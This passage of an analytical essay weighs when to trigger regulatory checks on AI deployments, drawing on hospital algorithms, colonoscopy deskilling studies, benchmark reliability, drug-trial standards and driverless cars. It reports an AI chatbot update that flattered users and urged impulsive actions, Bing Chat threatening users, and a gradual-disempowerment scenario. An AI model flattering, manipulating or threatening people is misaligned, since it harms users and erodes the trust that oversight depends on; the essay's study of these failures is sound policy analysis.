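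Some of the AI attacks are also much easier to check than others. Green (2026) points out on his blog that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can see whether it works. The AES result is subtler, and human experts have to confirm it. A regulator would need such experts, and VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models in this way. He reports that the agency already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the United States has something like an ability-based trigger for oversight of misuse, but outsiders can't tell which abilities set it off or whether it works.

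An ability trigger is better than a benefit trigger for dangers that people have already recognised. Expected benefit can still prompt a search for dangers that people haven't yet recognised. When a developer forecasts a very large benefit, a regulator could ask which ability it depends on and what someone who wanted the opposite result could do with that ability. An invitation was enough to get the drug researchers to ask this about their own model, and they had an answer within hours. For the scheduling tool, the question would turn up no serious danger, and the review could end the same day.

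## How a beneficial AI deployment can hide its failures

A developer can test for a dangerous ability before release, but many other failures appear only after people start to rely on a system. Premise P3 is that visible benefit makes failures harder to see. If this is right, a hospital whose new diagnostic tool seems to be saving lives will take longer to discover that the tool is also causing deaths.

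Many successful systems have had hidden failures, but this supports P3 only if the success helped hide them. One test is to imagine the same failure in a system that helped less. If people would have found it sooner, the benefit helped conceal it. Otherwise, the two merely occurred together, and a regulator has no more reason to suspect a very successful system than a mediocre one.

### Gains for many patients can cover losses for a few

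Suppose a hospital treats 9,000 patients from one group and 1,000 from another, and 2% of each group die. A new tool halves deaths in the larger group, from 180 to 90, but doubles them in the smaller one, from 20 to 40. The hospital's total falls from 200 to 130, and the staff are pleased with the result. If the tool had prevented only five deaths in the larger group, the total would have risen to 215, and someone would probably have looked for the cause.

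In this example the benefit hides a loss, and a bigger benefit could hide a bigger loss. The remedy takes little effort, at least when the hospital knows which groups to compare.

The best-known real case is the algorithm, mentioned in the first section, that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

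The algorithm affected millions of patients, and it may well have helped many of them. But its success did not cancel out the loss in some total that hospitals were watching. The bias stayed hidden because people with less access to care cost less. A worse algorithm that predicted the same costs would have hidden the same bias, so here the benefit only accompanied the concealment. (The 46.5% is also for a corrected algorithm. It doesn't show how many Black patients would have received help if hospitals had used no algorithm at all.)

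### An update that users liked too much

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

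Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

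Some users presumably liked the update because it flattered them, so their approval was partly a symptom of the failure. The fault was therefore mainly a misleading measure, as with the bug that raised Bing's revenue. But P3 is about visible benefit, which need not be real. The testers had noticed that something was wrong, but the company went ahead because of the apparent benefit. If users had been indifferent to the update, the company would probably have taken the testers' doubts more seriously. This is moderate support for P3, though it comes from one company's account of one launch.

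The case counts against triggering scrutiny by the expected size of a change, because OpenAI had expected the GPT‑4o update to be fairly subtle. A trigger based on the number of users would have worked better, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### People check less when the AI is better

The most direct test of P3 is an experiment that randomly varied the quality of the AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical skill. Some worked alone. The others had recommendations from a perfect AI, a good one or a weaker one, and knew which kind they had. Because the applications described real people who had taken a maths test, Dell'Acqua could check every decision against the applicant's score.

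Recruiters who used a better AI judged applicants less accurately than recruiters who used a worse one. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and more often simply picked whomever it recommended.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. A recruiter can either follow the AI's advice or check the application, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If a mediocre AI leaves the recruiter 80% sure, checking removes a 20% chance of error. That gains 0.2 on average, more than the effort subtracts, so the recruiter checks. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 95% sure, checking would gain only 0.05, so the recruiter follows the advice and gets 5% of decisions wrong. Accuracy recovers only when the AI is close to perfect.

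Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real checking doesn't always find the right answer, but the tension remains as long as checking helps. In the experiment, unlike in the case of the cost-predicting algorithm, people looked less carefully because the AI was good, so they missed errors they would have caught with a worse one.

The experiment still covered only a single task with an unusually narrow goal. Dell'Acqua also told the recruiters how good their AI was, which a hospital seldom knows when it installs a tool. The results came mainly from experienced recruiters, and some of them apparently did badly with the perfect AI because they overruled it, which is a different problem from inattention.

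Having a person check the AI may offer less protection than it seems to. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement mattered most. One form of AI assistance made people much more accurate on the 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 that it had got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers directly adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. These results show that a person's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right, but the experiment didn't compare better and worse AI, so it can't show that the benefit caused people to miss the errors.

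### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Inattention might also continue after the AI is switched off. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

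Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre to allow for doctors getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

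The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

On examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared its AI days with its other days that winter would have seen a gain of 2.9 percentage points and concluded that the tool was working. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. If the doctors did lose skill, the loss made the tool look better by lowering the rate on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same effect has inflated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,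 thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

The drop may have other causes. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, as one would expect if chance had raised their rates that autumn. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

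Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its rooms.

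| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | In some rooms, while using AI in others | No decline over three years |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After the AI was gone | Experienced doctors 28.3% before, 27.2% after; inexperienced doctors 31.9% before, 36.3% after; neither change significant |

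The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would reconcile their result with the Polish one, but not with the Japanese one, because the Japanese doctors also kept using AI throughout. Three years of practice might have made up for some lost skill in Japan. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, treats the result as broadly reassuring, but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the AI's developers were part of the research team.

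*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence of doctors losing skill. If that study's result is real, it supports P3, since doctors have little reason to rely on a tool that doesn't help them. For now it is an early warning, and two later studies have failed to replicate the result.

Outside medicine, the evidence that AI help can weaken unaided performance is stronger. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, about half the participants could ask an AI for help with 11 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 71% of these, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 77%. An earlier version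 found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants may have left weaker ones in the AI group.

While the AI was available, the people who had it did better than those who didn't, so a teacher who looked just at those scores would have seen only improvement. The loss appeared after the AI was removed, mainly among people who had asked it for answers outright. People who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. The session took about 15 minutes and paid the same for right and wrong answers, so we can infer little from it about surgeons or pilots after a year of using AI.

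### Right 98% of the time

A high average can also hide a system's unreliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions. Every model answered every question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate how often each model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

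The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 answers right for an average of only 85.8% of families. The differences between models also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

These failures are hard to predict from a model's other answers. When one of the 12 best models made any errors in a family, it usually made them on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. A hospital that tested the model on only one of those three would conclude that it could do the task. The wrong answers also seldom came with a warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 7% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%.

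A more accurate model's failures take longer to find because they are rarer. The best model answers 97.8% of these questions correctly, so someone who tries 30 of them has roughly an even chance of seeing no mistake. The weakest model answers 68.7% correctly and would almost certainly make a mistake within the first ten.

But a beneficial deployment also has fewer failures to hide. The best model solved every family at least once and was unreliable on only 7.6% of them, compared with 80.1% for the weakest. The averages hid unreliability in both good and bad models, but most of the hidden unreliability was in the bad ones. This evidence suggests that the benefit mostly accompanies the concealment rather than causes it. The benefit does become a cause when people behave like Dell'Acqua's recruiters and stop checking for the 2% of failures because the AI succeeds 98% of the time.

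The benchmark probably overstates the problem in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. A person working alone also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final set.

### When everyone depends on the same systems

The largest claim about hidden failure is that incremental AI development could slowly erode people's influence over the systems that run society, to the point of an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue for this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* but don't measure it. They argue that it could happen without hostile AI or a single transformative advance, because it could grow out of current trends and incentives.

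For example, a good diagnostic tool might spread because each hospital that adopts it gets better results. Medical schools might then train fewer people to read scans, since the tool does it well. After 15 years, every hospital might rely on the tool, and few doctors could tell whether it had started to get worse. Each step would have been an improvement at the time, but would also have removed a way to spot later failures.

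In this scenario the benefit clearly causes the concealment, because people come to depend only on tools that work. The scenario fits P3 better than any of the real cases, but no one has observed it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If growing dependence led to conspicuous breakdowns, people might pull back.

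There is some evidence for one small part of the story, that a hospital could check one company's AI against another's and still miss errors. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused little trouble. Two systems can therefore be wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

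### Do successful systems get watched more closely?

A good argument against P3 is that people use successful systems more, so more people can notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own data had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. An unpopular chatbot with the same fault might have kept it for months. Kelly and colleagues also started their list of easy tasks from failures that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out.

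In both examples, users could see the failure on their screens. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma goes home reassured, unaware that there is anything to report. The cost-predicting algorithm affected millions of people, and researchers found its bias by comparing the health of patients with the same risk score. Heavy use therefore exposes failures that users can recognise, but when they can't recognise a failure, it mainly means that more people are affected.

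Harmful systems can hide their failures too. The insurer's tool in case C makes care cheaper but is expected to cause a hundred deaths a year. The insurer could report its savings every month, while the deaths would be scattered among patients who were already ill, and it would have an obvious motive not to count them. P3 therefore doesn't establish that beneficial systems hide their failures better than harmful ones. The case for a sign-neutral trigger requires only that a good forecast doesn't guarantee that failures will be noticed without anyone looking for them. A harm-only trigger would already lead to a review of the insurer's tool.

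Disappointing AI systems may hide the fewest failures, because people stop using them. Zhou describes a three-month trial of a colonoscopy tool at a hospital in California. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the tool and 41.8% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The hospital did not keep the tool, which also ended its exposure to any other faults the tool had. If the tool had raised the detection rate by five percentage points, the hospital might have used it for years, giving any such faults time to do damage.

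### What monitoring has to record

A review before launch can't detect whether doctors will lose skill by using a tool, so much of the oversight has to come from monitoring afterwards. Routine records can reveal which doctors a tool is helping, as the Norwegian study shows. Pedersen and colleagues used Gastronet, a national registry of colonoscopy quality, and found that detection rose slightly with AI for the 13 doctors combined, from 29.7% to 31.5%. The rise came from the inexperienced doctors, who improved from 31.9% to 39.5%. The experienced doctors showed no measurable benefit. Their rate went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could be chance.

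This research was slow, however. The Norwegian study ran from November 2021 to June 2025. Budzyń and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2022 but didn't publish the result until August 2025. By then, doctors at other hospitals could have been losing skill for years. OpenAI needed two days because its users were reporting the problem. In medicine, someone has to decide in advance which figures to collect, then review them soon enough to act on them.

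In a letter that shares the title of the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They don't think every loss of skill is bad, because a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can focus more on other things. It becomes dangerous when a hospital lets doctors lose the skills they will need if the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to this letter and two others, Budzyń's team agreed that the field needs proper trials and described its own study as hypothesis-generating.

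For case B, the new diagnostic tool with little evidence, hospitals could use days without AI to learn whether their doctors could still manage alone. But if the tool does save a hundred lives a year, switching it off one day in twenty would lead to about five more deaths a year, so simulation is the better choice wherever it is realistic enough.

Days without AI can't fully replace a record of how the doctors performed before the tool arrived. In Poland, the tool looked helpful when AI days were compared with other days, and only the figures from the previous autumn gave reason to doubt this. A hospital that wants such figures has to collect them before it starts using the tool.

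## When a check is worth the delay it causes

If a life-saving tool is kept out of hospitals while somebody studies it, patients die whom it could have saved. This is the main difficulty for P4, the premise that a check is usually worth the delay it causes. Basic probability theory is enough to test the premise on the four invented deployments from the first section, and drug trials and driverless cars provide some further evidence.

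### The value of a perfect check

A check does good only if it changes what somebody does. In case B, the evidence for a new diagnostic tool is thin, but hospitals expect it to save 100 lives a year, so they will install it unless a check gives them reason not to. If a check confirms that the tool saves lives, they install it anyway and the check changes nothing. If the check reveals that the tool causes more deaths than it prevents, they cancel it. If the possible effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 lives a year, there is about a 16% chance that the tool is harmful, and in that case it would cause an average of about 53 net deaths a year. The check therefore saves an expected 0.16 × 53, or roughly 8 lives a year.

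A regulator who expects case C, the cost-cutting care tool, to cause 100 deaths a year will refuse it, so a check helps only if it shows that C would save lives. The chance of that is also about 16%.

To get a general formula, let m be the mean and s the standard deviation of a system's net effect, in lives per year. Suppose a check reveals the true effect exactly, and the regulator then allows the system only if the effect is good. The formula uses φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π), which is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at x, and Φ(x), which is the probability that a number drawn from that distribution is below x.

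1. Write the true effect as m + sZ, where Z follows the standard bell curve. The effect is good when Z is above −m/s, and the probability of that is Φ(m/s).
2. With the check, the result is m + sZ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its average is m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s). The second term appears because the average of Z, counting every value below −m/s as zero, is φ(m/s).
3. Without the check, the average result is m if m is positive, and zero if m is negative, because the regulator refuses the system.
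4. Subtract the third step from the second. If m is positive, m·Φ(m/s) − m equals −m·Φ(−m/s). If m is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and m·Φ(m/s) is the same as −|m|·Φ(−|m|/s).

Both cases give the same answer:

Value of a perfect check = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

For B, this is 100 × 0.242 − 100 × 0.159, or 8.33 lives a year using unrounded inputs. The result for C is also 8.33, because the formula uses only the size of m and the bell curve is symmetrical. For A, the well-tested triage tool, it is 50 × 0.0540 − 100 × 0.0228 ≈ 0.42. For D, the scheduling tool, it is 0.08, or about one life every twelve years, which would hardly justify the reviewers' time.

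B's mean and standard deviation are both a hundred times D's, so the check on B is worth a hundred times as much as the check on D. If bigger forecasts tend to be wrong by proportionally bigger amounts, regulators should spend more of their effort on bigger systems.

But a large expected effect doesn't by itself make a check valuable. If B's expected benefit were 200 lives instead of 100, with the same standard deviation, the check would save only 0.85 lives a year, because B would be so unlikely to do harm. If the expected benefit were zero, so that nobody could tell whether the tool helped or hurt, the check would save about 40 lives a year. And if several good trials cut B's standard deviation from 100 to 25, a further perfect check would save less than one life in 5,000 years.

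### What a six-month wait does

Suppose hospitals would use each system for ten years and a perfect check takes half a year. If they install B without a check, they can expect to save 10 × 100 = 1,000 lives. If they wait for the result, they lose half a year of use but can expect to save 9.5 × 108.33 ≈ 1,029 lives, about 29 more. If they wait for the same check on A, they can expect to save 9.5 × 100.42 ≈ 954 lives, about 46 fewer than if they install it without a check.

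Hospitals could also install B at once and check it while using it. They would then save an expected 50 lives in the first half-year and 1,029 afterwards, for a gain of 79.

The table compares these options with acting on the forecast alone, which means installing A, B and D and refusing C.

| Case | Lives gained over ten years: check first | Lives gained over ten years: deploy while checking | Longest wait worth accepting |
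|---|---|---|---|
| A | −46 | +4 | About two weeks |
| B | +29 | +79 | About nine months |
| C | +79 | +29 | Any wait short of ten years |
| D | +0.3 | +0.8 | About nine months |

The expected effects of B and C are equal in size but opposite in direction. A check is equally valuable for both, but hospitals should use B while the check runs and keep C out until it is over. The direction of the expected effect therefore matters once waiting has a downside.

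The calculation for C assumes that somebody would refuse it without a check, but the insurer saves money by using it and may install it unless a regulator steps in. If the insurer would install it, examining C is worth about 108 lives a year, because the check also prevents the 100 deaths that everyone already expected. A regulator with time for only one of the two systems should then choose C. Most of the gain would come from the power to refuse C, and very little from what the examination revealed.

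Using B during the check is the better choice only if hospitals can withdraw it and its harm then stops. The average already includes the deaths B might cause in the first half-year. But a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can't recover as soon as it withdraws B. If a harmful version of B would cause more than about 315 further deaths after its withdrawal, waiting would be better, because a 16% chance of 315 deaths is an expected loss of about 50 lives, the same number that starting early saves.

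These results depend quite heavily on how long the wait is and how long the hospitals use B. If the hospitals replaced B after three years, a half-year wait would lose about 29 lives, and the longest wait worth accepting would be about twelve weeks. A wait of four and a half years, the average for a full American environmental impact statement in the 2010s, would lose about 400 lives even with ten years of use.

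Delay does less harm when the forecast benefit is exaggerated. If a regulator adjusts B for the invented record of earlier hospital tools, as Smith and Winkler recommend, B's expected benefit falls to about 31 lives a year and its standard deviation to about 37. A perfect check is then worth only about 4 lives a year, but the longest worthwhile wait over ten years grows from nine months to fourteen, because much less benefit is lost in each month without the tool.

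### Noisy checks and rare disasters

No real check is perfect, so suppose the half-year check on B is a study with a standard error of 100 lives a year. Hospitals would sometimes cancel a good tool or keep a bad one, so the check would be worth about 2.5 lives a year instead of 8.3. Waiting for the study before using the tool would lose 26 lives over ten years, but running the study while the tool is in use would still gain 24.

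Even a big study might be no more precise than that. Imagine a hospital group that treats 100,000 patients a year, of whom 2% die, and gives the tool to a random half of its patients for six months. About 500 people would die in each half. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between them by about 31 deaths, equivalent to about 125 deaths a year across the whole group. So a quick check often can't settle whether a tool changes the number of deaths in hospital, and P4 is much weaker for checks that keep a promising system out of use.

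The bell curve is another source of error. Two tools can share B's mean and standard deviation and still differ a great deal:

- One is equally likely to save 200 lives a year or none. It can't do net harm, so a check is worth nothing.
- The other has a 90% chance of saving 133 lives a year and a 10% chance of costing 200. A perfect check is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 lives a year.

The bell curve can make a well-tested system look safer than anyone could know it to be. It gives A about a one-in-a-billion chance of causing 200 deaths a year. Under the least favourable distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, a perfect check on A would save nearly 6 lives a year on average instead of 0.42, roughly enough to offset the lives lost by waiting half a year.

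The formula also assumes that people either use a system or drop it. This understates the value of checks, since a good one may show developers how to fix a fault. But the formula can also overstate their value, because it assumes that people act on the result. The history of accelerated approval suggests that they don't always do so, since regulators can leave a product on sale after a trial has failed.

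### Would a complete estimate of harm do the same job?

Defenders of harm-only triggers can use this arithmetic to support their view. When the expected effect is good, a check has value only because the system might do more harm than good. The check's value equals the expected loss from bad outcomes, which is the chance of a net loss multiplied by the average size of that loss. This is very close to the usual definition of risk. A regulator who had a complete estimate of that loss, without asking about benefits, would get 8.33 for B, 0.42 for A and 0.08 for D. With a threshold of five expected deaths a year, the regulator would examine only B. Counting B's large benefit as an extra reason to examine it would not change these decisions.

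The algebra is correct, but it depends on a complete estimate, which nobody has. Reviewers usually add up the failures they can describe. If B's reviewers can think only of rare misdiagnoses that come to one expected death a year, their estimate omits the other seven deaths and the tool stays below the threshold.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several reasons to expect such gaps in AI. One is that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that would have helped other researchers. Another is that some harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but subtler bias remains in the words the model associates with that group.

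Other harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. They were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each launch would still survive nine launches almost 39% of the time.

The objector can reply that a harm nobody has thought of will also be missing from B's standard deviation, so the sign-neutral regulator will miss it too. That is true if reviewers estimate the spread by listing what could go wrong. They can instead estimate it from how far forecasts for earlier tools missed, since a record of large misses justifies a wide spread even when nobody can name the next cause. But a harm-only regulator could use the same record to add a margin for unknown harms.

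At that point the two sides are quite close. The margin would have to be larger for a tool that affects more patients, so the harm-only regulator would also be using size to decide what to check. The remaining question is whether a forecast of benefit or an estimate of harm is easier to obtain. A developer usually advertises its forecast of benefit and has little reason to search for harms, so it is easier to start with the forecast, at least until developers learn that forecasting a large benefit attracts reviewers.

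Casper and colleagues focus on risks and don't propose examining benefits. They want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study risks. They are answering researchers who want strong evidence before any "highly committal policy". A short first check commits a government to very little, so it should be easier for both groups to accept than a ban or a long licensing process.

### Stricter trials for milder diseases

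Drug regulators make this tradeoff when they set the standard for trials. They usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that figure should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. By their calculation, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, for which they recommend 23.9% to 27.8%, but too lax for the much less deadly prostate cancer, for which they recommend 1.2% to 1.5%.

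Montazerhodjat and Lo set out the method in an earlier working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They count the harm of approving a useless drug that has side effects, the harm of rejecting a drug that works, and the harm done during the trial. If the drug is useless, half the participants take it without benefit. If it works, every extra participant delays it a little for everyone with the disease. They assume that the drug is as likely to work as not, and look for the number of participants and the approval threshold that minimise the total expected harm.

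The result depends mostly on the severity of the disease. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines deaths and disability, pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of treatment score 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it is somewhat less bad.

Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, 50 of which work. With conventional trials that have a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, regulators would approve 45 working drugs and about one useless one. With the trials that Montazerhodjat and Lo prefer, they would approve 49 working drugs and 14 useless ones. Doctors would have four more working drugs for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it, but might need years to find out which 14 to stop prescribing.

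Montazerhodjat and Lo also find that a trial should be larger when its result will affect more patients, which directly supports letting the size of an impact determine how closely regulators look. Their ideal trial has 2,414 people in each group for prostate cancer, which affects 3.7 million Americans in their data, and 1,027 for pancreatic cancer, which affects about 23,000. But for diseases with more than 500,000 patients, the ideal trial shrinks as the disease becomes more severe, because patients suffer more harm while they wait for the treatment.

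Their exact percentages are less trustworthy than this pattern, because they use a single figure for side effects across all 25 diseases and leave out what patients and insurers pay for useless drugs. For an AI tool, severity could also vary between hospitals. A rural hospital with nobody to read its scans would lose much more by waiting for case B than a city hospital with a dozen radiologists, so a quick release might be right for the first and a longer trial for the second.

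### Driverless cars that are better than people but not perfect

The best-known estimate of what waiting costs is about driverless cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a computer model of road safety that takes account of how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and how quickly people adopt them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its scenarios. (RAND is an American research organisation.)

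Kalra and Groves compared selling driverless cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In one example, Americans can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars learn from experience on the road and are about 90% safer by 2035. If regulators instead insist that the cars be nearly perfect, they reach buyers in 2040. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them.

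This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it says little against checking. The model starts from the assumption that the cars are 10% safer, and somebody would have to establish that first. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to do so. The wait in the comparison is also 20 years, whereas a six-month check would lose far fewer lives. Kalra thought the best moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because public anger over one crash could bring the industry to a halt. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company that develops driverless vehicles. According to RAND, this had no influence on the research.)

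Real driving data are now available to compare with the model. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Compared with average drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

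An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found much the same for an earlier period. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Their rate of crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report was 68% lower overall, but ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on few crashes.

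If Waymo's figures are right, a rule keeping its cars off the road until they were perfect would have led to hundreds of avoidable injuries. We can't conclude from this record that releasing cars only 10% safer than human drivers would have gone equally well. Waymo's cars seem to be far safer than that, and the company tests each new version against its own safety criteria before release.

Waymo still can't tell whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because deaths are too rare. If a regulator had required proof of fewer deaths before the public launch in 2020, Waymo still couldn't launch. At the rough national rate of one death per 86 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, so even a record of no deaths could be luck.

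Waymo's launch resembles using case B while checking it. The cars arrived a few cities at a time, and companies had to report their crashes. But the check is worse than it should be. Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers the figure, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. The researchers also had to read hundreds of crash reports and judge which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the study, calls this method "unsustainable" as the number of cars grows. The 79 lives that hospitals gain by using B during a check also depend on somebody collecting the data, because without it the hospitals would be using B unchecked.

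### Why the existing delay can seem right

People may also misjudge delays because they prefer things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. One of its examples is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. In each group, about 60% preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, and fewer than 6% wanted what the other group had.

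Bostrom and Ord propose detecting status quo bias by asking people who object to increasing a quantity whether decreasing it would be better. Anyone who objects to both should have a reason to think the present amount is about right, since most possible amounts aren't.

The 2.5% standard in drug trials is a good target for this test. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that it came to medicine from other industries, chiefly manufacturing, so it is unlikely to be ideal for every disease. Someone who opposes a looser standard for pancreatic cancer should be able to explain why a stricter one would also be wrong. A decent answer may be that a single standard is simple and keeps companies from lobbying to have their drug's disease classed as more severe.

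Bostrom and Ord accept, in a passage quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Reversal Test*, that people can often meet the reversal test's challenge. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they overlooked another way to meet it and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

Part of the bias comes from treating losses as worse than missed gains. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safe programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when they described it as letting 400 die. An official who delays case B by half a year gives up an expected 50 lives, which are missed gains. Nobody will ever know who those people were, whereas if the official approves B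 and it kills 50 patients, the patients' families will know.

When deciding whether to delay B, it can also help to ask whether a pause of the same length would be acceptable if hospitals already used it. Suppose a researcher wants to switch B off everywhere for half a year to study it. This would be expected to cause 50 deaths, the same number as a half-year wait before launch. A regulator who would refuse the researcher but insist on the wait should be able to explain the difference, perhaps by pointing to doctors who have lost the skill to manage without the tool. The same question can expose a bias in favour of AI, since hospitals that already use B may continue to use it on the basis of evidence that would never have persuaded them to buy it.

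## Four ways to trigger oversight, tried on the same cases

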